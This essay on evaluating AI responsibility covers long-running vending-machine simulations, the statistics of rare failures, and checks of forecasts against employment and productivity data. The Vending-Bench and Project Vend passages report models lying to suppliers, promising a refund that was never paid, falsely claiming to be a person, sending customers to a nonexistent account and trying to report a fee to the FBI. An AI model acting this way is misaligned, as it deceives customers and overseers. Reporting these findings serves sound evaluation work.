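The longest tests of responsibility involve shops rather than servers, but many of the same difficulties arise. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. Each decision is easy, but it is hard to keep making sensible ones for months.

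Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one human who tried the task finished with $844. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing. Every model had runs that went wrong, often because it misread a delivery date or lost track of an order and then never recovered. In one run, a model treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not prevent them.

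Scores have since risen a lot. Andon Labs, which made the simulation, released a harder version that lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 in this version. It also reported that the model had lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. The score counted only money, so it included no penalty for this dishonesty.

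In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers for about a month, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude turned down $100 for drinks that cost about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and let staff talk it into discounts. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day, it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

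A second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and better tools, and the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic partly credited new procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Customers could still manipulate Claude. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that US law bans such contracts. At the start of 2026, Cotra still listed in Planned Obsolescence running a vending machine profitably as something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do.

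Tests of single tasks would have missed most of these problems. A single discount is harmless, but staff tell each other about it and soon everyone asks for one. A forgotten order does no damage until the stock runs out. Similarly, an AI in charge of the ticket website might switch off a noisy alarm for a good reason, forget about it, and miss a real failure three weeks later. A tester would not see this happen if they reset the system after every incident.

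### Showing that failures are rare

Even a long trial with no disasters may prove little, because the failures that matter most are rare. Suppose the ticket company will accept an AI only if it makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 incidents. If the true rate is *p* and the incidents are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a disaster is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs enough trials that an AI with exactly that rate would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record:

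0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a disaster are therefore enough. If one disaster occurs, the company needs about 4,740 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. With no failures, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the company wants to rule out, so after 60 perfect trials the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

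This test will often reject an AI that is good enough. A system that makes a disastrous mistake once in 2,000 incidents meets the company's standard, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without one. Even a system that makes one in 10,000 incidents has only a 74% chance.

The trials needn't be expensive. In Incident-Arena, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $3.28 per attempt, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $10,000, plus the cost of the servers. Finding enough different faults is harder. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts, but they divided them among ten models and used the same 20 tasks for all of them. If an AI never makes a disastrous mistake on those 20 tasks, running them another 100 times will reveal very little about whether it would make one on a new task.

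SREGym's tools could produce more variety, with 47 basic faults and 3,623 workable combinations of a fault and a program to put it in. A tester could draw 3,000 trials at random from these combinations and use the formula, but the result would apply only to that list, which leaves out any kind of failure that nobody has thought of. The combinations also repeat the same faults, so an AI that doesn't understand failing disks will fail in every program where the tester puts one.

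Real incidents avoid that problem but arrive too slowly. At one serious incident a week, the company would wait almost 58 years for 3,000. It could pool its records with those of hundreds of other companies that use the same AI, but those incidents might not be independent trials either, because a faulty update could make the AI fail everywhere on the same day. Developers also release new models every few months, and each could fail in new ways.

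Time without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If disasters happen at random at an average rate of three a year, there is a 5% chance of a year with none, so one such year can't rule out a rate of nearly three a year.

### What experienced operators can add

A program that records only success or failure misses things that experienced engineers can learn from each incident. In SREGym, AI systems repaired 22% to 62% of the faults they had diagnosed wrongly, sometimes because a standard remedy happened to work. An engineer reading the record would see that the AI had been lucky and might guess which similar fault it would fail to repair. Engineers can also spot near misses, such as a command that would have deleted the bookings database if the AI hadn't mistyped its name.

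However, expert reviewers can't make ten incidents as informative as 3,000. They may be confident that an AI would handle a rare failure well, but that is a forecast, and they have little experience with how AI systems fail. They also know how each incident ended, which makes a risky decision look better if it worked. And they will never review an incident that nobody noticed, though checking some randomly chosen quiet days as carefully as the days with known incidents would help. As in METR's study of code maintainers, the reviewers should also judge incidents that people handled, without knowing whether a person or the AI handled each one.

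A supervised trial period also tests the AI on the real workload, including customers who try to cheat and vague requests from colleagues. It usually makes sense to increase the AI's authority in stages. At first the AI only recommends actions, then it acts after an engineer approves, and finally it acts alone while engineers watch.

Success at one stage is limited evidence of success at the next. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems proposed an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly, so a company that tested only its AI's diagnoses would learn little about its repairs. Supervision also hides mistakes by preventing their consequences. If engineers quietly correct the AI twice a week, the website may run all year without problems, and the company may conclude that it no longer needs the engineers. The company should record every correction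 and ask what would have happened if the engineers hadn't made it.

Drills can partly make up for the shortage of rare events. Operators can break a copy of the website without warning, in ways the AI hasn't seen, and compare the AI's response with a human team's. Drills still test only failures that people can imagine, but experienced operators can imagine far more failures than a list of 47 includes.

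### Two criteria for the claim

We can now write two complete versions of the claim about the ticket website. Both are illustrations, not recommendations, and a hospital would want stricter numbers.

| | Scripted criterion | Criterion judged by operators |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The AI resolves faults when asked | The AI can be responsible for the website |
| Duration | 3,000 faults, drawn at random from a large secret list, with one hour for each on a fresh copy of the site | 12 months on the live site, including the holiday rush, plus 12 surprise drills on a copy |
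| Permitted help | Manuals and the usual tools, but no human help | Technicians replace hardware, managers answer business questions, and engineers give up to 20 hours of advice in the year |
| Error limit | Repairs at least 95% of the faults, and never destroys data or acts outside its permitted area | No permanent loss of bookings, no more than four hours offline, no incident that engineers have to take over, and decisions rated at least as highly as a human team's |
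| Judge | A program that checks the site under traffic, after a restart and after cleanup | Three experienced operators from outside the company, who don't know which decisions were the AI's |

Meeting the scripted criterion would show, with 95% confidence, that the AI does serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 faults of the listed kinds. The operators' criterion can't measure the risk of rare disasters as precisely, but it covers all seven duties.

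Imagine an AI that is excellent at repairs but acts only in response to alerts. It repairs 2,950 of the 3,000 faults, harms nothing, and easily passes the scripted criterion. The company then puts it in charge of the live site. The disks fill up a little more each week, but the alert threshold is set too high, and the AI never checks it. On the busiest day of the year, in December, the disks are full and the site stops selling tickets for nine hours, so the AI fails the operators' criterion. The scripted trials didn't expose this weakness because every copy of the site started with plenty of free disk space.

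Another AI might pass the operators' criterion but fail the scripted one. It orders new disks in September, refuses to release untested software before a holiday, and asks an engineer before it touches the bookings database. In the scripted test, it has nobody to ask and can run out of time on too many faults to pass.

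## How the measurements compare with forecasts and employment

People usually want test results so they can predict something else, such as how AI will score next year or how many accountants firms will need. Some predictions of both kinds are now old enough to check. Forecasters have often underestimated how well AI would do on tests, but the best-known forecast about a job greatly overestimated AI.

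### Forecasts of test scores

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given chances of 7% to 20% to the scores that AI reached on three well-known test suites, while experts had given 21% to 44%. The same general improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

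The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or extend the current trend.

More recently, experts underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a suite of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert on the LEAP panel predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The suite's problems change over time, so later models may score lower on newer ones, but the institute will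 count the result as at least 33%.

The experts were clearly wrong about GPT-5.2's score, but they may have been less wrong about its underlying ability. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant solving about two. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes 14%. By spring 2026, LEAP's panelists had raised their expectations of AI's impact from nine months earlier, perhaps because they had noticed the pattern.

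Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug fixes | 88% | 80.9% |
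| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The respondents were not typical experts, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. The outdated starting figure in the survey explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed a range of growth rates that went up to a tripling in a year, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have produced only $19.2 billion.

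Revenue is closer to real use than a test score is, because customers are paying for the product. But it doesn't show whether they are using it to replace an employee, using it to help one, or only trying it out before cancelling. A forecaster could predict every test score correctly and still know little about how firms will use the models.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI taking over coding at a leading AI company and then quickly surpassing people at everything else. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, which the project published in early 2026, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18.

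The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters combined their predictions. Averages over categories gave 58% to 66%, while the mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which would dominate the result if every prediction counted equally.

The forecasters overestimated progress most visibly on SWE-bench Verified, where they predicted 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Because of the faulty tests OpenAI found, a model could legitimately reach only about 84%, slightly below the forecast, so part of the apparent slowness came from the suite. The suite can't be the whole reason, since 74.5% is also well short of 84%.

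METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The published curve therefore made AI look well behind schedule when the horizon was almost exactly where the underlying model had put it.

By August 2026, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). The forecasters had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores that had come out low, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up. They also graded their own scenario, but they published the individual predictions, so a critic can recalculate the result.

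The same update changed how the group predicts when an automated coder will arrive. The forecasters had based their dates on time horizons, but decided it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give the most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers, and some to AI companies' revenue. This makes the target easier to define. But the evidence on speed comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and METR's trial of developers showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster.

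### Radiology

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made the best-known failed forecast about a job. He said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Gans writes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on stage objected.

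Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the US rose by about 10% over those ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. A doctor who began to specialise in 2016 would have qualified around 2022, so anyone who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career in a profession that is now short of people.

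Radiologists use AI to decide which scans need urgent attention, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators have approved, 1,041 are for radiology, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026). One company that drafts the conclusions of reports claims to save a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

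For Hinton's forecast to come true, AI had to read scans better than radiologists, reading scans had to be nearly the whole job, and hospitals had to let AI read them. The second and third conditions clearly failed. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if an AI missed a tumour.

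The number of radiologists doesn't show whether the first condition failed. Even if AI had overtaken radiologists at reading scans in 2021, the payment rule would have kept a physician in charge of the final reading. The approved devices don't show it either, since a device can be approved for a narrow purpose, such as moving urgent scans to the front of the queue. Hinton has since clarified that he was talking only about image analysis. That narrower claim may have been closer to the truth, but it doesn't justify his advice, which only made sense if the job was going to disappear.

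Growing demand also protected radiologists. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans faster and cheaper to produce. If that figure refers to the total number of cases, each radiologist was handling at least 14% more cases (1.25 / 1.10), and hospitals still needed more radiologists. If demand had stayed flat, hospitals with the same gain per radiologist would have needed about 12% fewer radiologists.

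Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, argues that a complex job won't disappear until AI can do all of it, because doctors use the time it saves them for other tasks. He notes that accountants survived spreadsheets by moving into advisory work. He is right about whether the job survives, but his argument gives little indication of how many people will have it.

The shortage of people to operate scanners is also poor evidence against Hinton. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, writes that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market its size would normally have. These workers take the images but don't interpret them, so hospitals would still need them even if an AI read every scan perfectly.

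### Exposure scores and young workers

A single profession may be unusual, so economists have also checked exposure scores against employment across hundreds of occupations. In a review, Epoch AI found that data on hiring and wages had partly confirmed earlier scores for ordinary software and industrial robots. The evidence on language models is newer and more disputed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) provides one of the most direct checks. It uses payroll records from 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers ranked more than 730 occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into five groups. The table shows how fast employment has grown since then in the most and least exposed groups:

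| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% a year | +2.0% a year |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% a year | +2.0% a year |

The rates for young workers add up to a gap of about 18% over the nearly three and a half years to April 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose earlier study the Stanford project extends, put the gap at 19% in *No Widespread Displacement* (2026). Employment fell among young software developers and customer service workers but grew among young home health aides.

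The gap shrinks with age and disappears among older workers. The exposure scores alone would not have predicted this, because an occupation has the same score whether the worker is 23 or 50. One possible reason is that beginners do more of the routine work that AI handles well. Another is that firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff. If the second reason is correct, the gap should spread to older workers as today's small groups of recruits age.

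How people use AI also seems to matter. The researchers used records of how people work with Claude to distinguish occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly collaborate with the model. Young people's employment did worse in occupations where users handed over more tasks, but it showed no clear relationship with how much users collaborated. This supports the earlier warning that exposure measures combine work AI helps people do with work it does in their place. However, people may be quicker to hand over work in occupations that were already shrinking.

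Many studies, including work by the Budget Lab at Yale, find no effect on total employment. This is consistent with the Stanford result. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of the Stanford sample. If their share is similar in exposed occupations, an 18% fall in their employment would reduce total employment in those occupations by about 1.3%, which economists could easily miss in a national survey.

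The more serious challenge comes from studies that find the same fall among young workers but attribute it to something else. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Lambert and Schindler (2026) conclude in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work can explain the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs. Firms might, for instance, find beginners harder to train remotely. The Stanford researchers say the pattern they found remains after they account for remote work. The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that people can do from home are mostly done on a computer, where language models are also most useful.

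In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but employment changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were causing the fall, we would expect a larger fall at firms that encourage its use, unless staff at other firms were using it just as much. In US data, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't. Tucker (2026) adds that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT was released.

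There is strong evidence that young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen, but the evidence that AI caused most of the fall is weaker. People with up to a year's experience made up 15% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023 and about 7% by late 2025, and the median expert on the LEAP panel expects the share to stay close to 7% until 2040. Some panelists attributed this to AI and others to the wider economy.

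GDPval and the Remote Labor Index date only from autumn 2025, so it is too early to check their scores against employment in the same way.

### More code and fewer extra products

Employment is a slow and indirect measure, so researchers have also looked at what workers produce. Programming is the easiest work to study this way because it leaves detailed records.

He and colleagues found that the amount of merged code doubled under a company mandate to use AI. Merged code is a better measure than all the code AI writes, because reviewers have accepted it. The mandate also reduces selection bias, because the results include people who wouldn't have chosen to use AI. But doubling the merged code doesn't double what customers get. Developers can split one change into several, write longer code for the same feature, or fix hundreds of trivial faults that nobody had time for before. METR's study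 of maintainers and *Merged, Not Measured* both showed that reviewers also make mistakes about what to accept.

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and leaves everything else unchanged. Releases would then rise by 30% if coding had taken up about 36% of the work of producing one. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it, getting approval and talking to users. This is only a rough check, since 180% is the largest increase the researchers found and may not apply to the same developers as the 30%.

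A bottleneck is one possible explanation, but developers may also be putting more into each release, which would make the real gain larger than 30%, or writing more code that they later abandon. Downloads could help distinguish these explanations, since users should want better software. But people have limited time to try new programs, so total downloads probably wouldn't double even if every developer released twice as many apps.

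The same loss of signal appears in data on the whole economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 signs of explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra workers and equipment don't explain, showed no break from recent years. One of the two strong signs was a rise in the share of income going to owners of capital, but that rise began long before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about AI.

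### Why a good score may change nothing

When AI does well on a test but employment and output barely move, there are three main explanations. The test may have measured the wrong thing, so that the AI can't do the work after all. The AI may be able to do the work, but laws, costs or habits prevent firms from using it. Or firms may have started using it too recently for the effects to show. Each can be checked:

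| Explanation | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The measure was wrong | Have AI do a random sample of real work alongside staff, without using its results | It does much worse than it did on the test |
| The ability isn't deployed | Compare similar workplaces with different rules or access to AI | AI does the work well, but staffing or output changes only where firms can use it |
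| Too little time has passed | Follow the firms that adopted AI first | The effect grows with each year since adoption |

For radiology, a hospital could have an AI read a random sample of past scans, including those of patients whose disease appeared only later, and compare its mistakes with the radiologists' original ones. If the AI missed more tumours, the claim about image reading would have failed too. If it missed fewer, researchers could look for a country or insurer that pays for scans without a physician's final reading and see whether hospitals there employ fewer radiologists. People can always defend a forecast without a deadline by saying that too little time has passed, but they can no longer defend Hinton's that way because he set a limit of ten years.

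Two kinds of jobs are most useful for telling whether AI or remote work reduced young people's employment: on-site jobs that AI could help with, and remote jobs that AI can't help with much. AI would be the more likely cause if employment fell only in the on-site jobs, and remote work would be if it fell only in the remote ones. Researchers should also check whether each decline began before ChatGPT was released.

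Manning suggests an experiment that AI companies could run at little extra cost. They often release a new model to some customers before others, so with their cooperation economists could compare firms that received it early with similar firms still waiting. The comparison would be fairest if the company chose the early firms at random, since the firms that ask first probably have the most to gain. It would also have to last long enough for firms to change their hiring, and most early-access periods are probably too short. Larger firms could run the same experiment internally by giving AI to some teams a year before others.

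Even a perfect experiment of this kind could mislead someone who looked only at the number of jobs. Manning gives the example of copy editors. When AI makes them faster, they may earn more because they finish more assignments, or less because the price of each assignment falls. If lower prices attract enough new customers, AI could be doing half of all copy-editing while the number of copy editors stays the same. Researchers therefore need to record how much work customers order and whether people or AI do it, as well as how many people firms employ.
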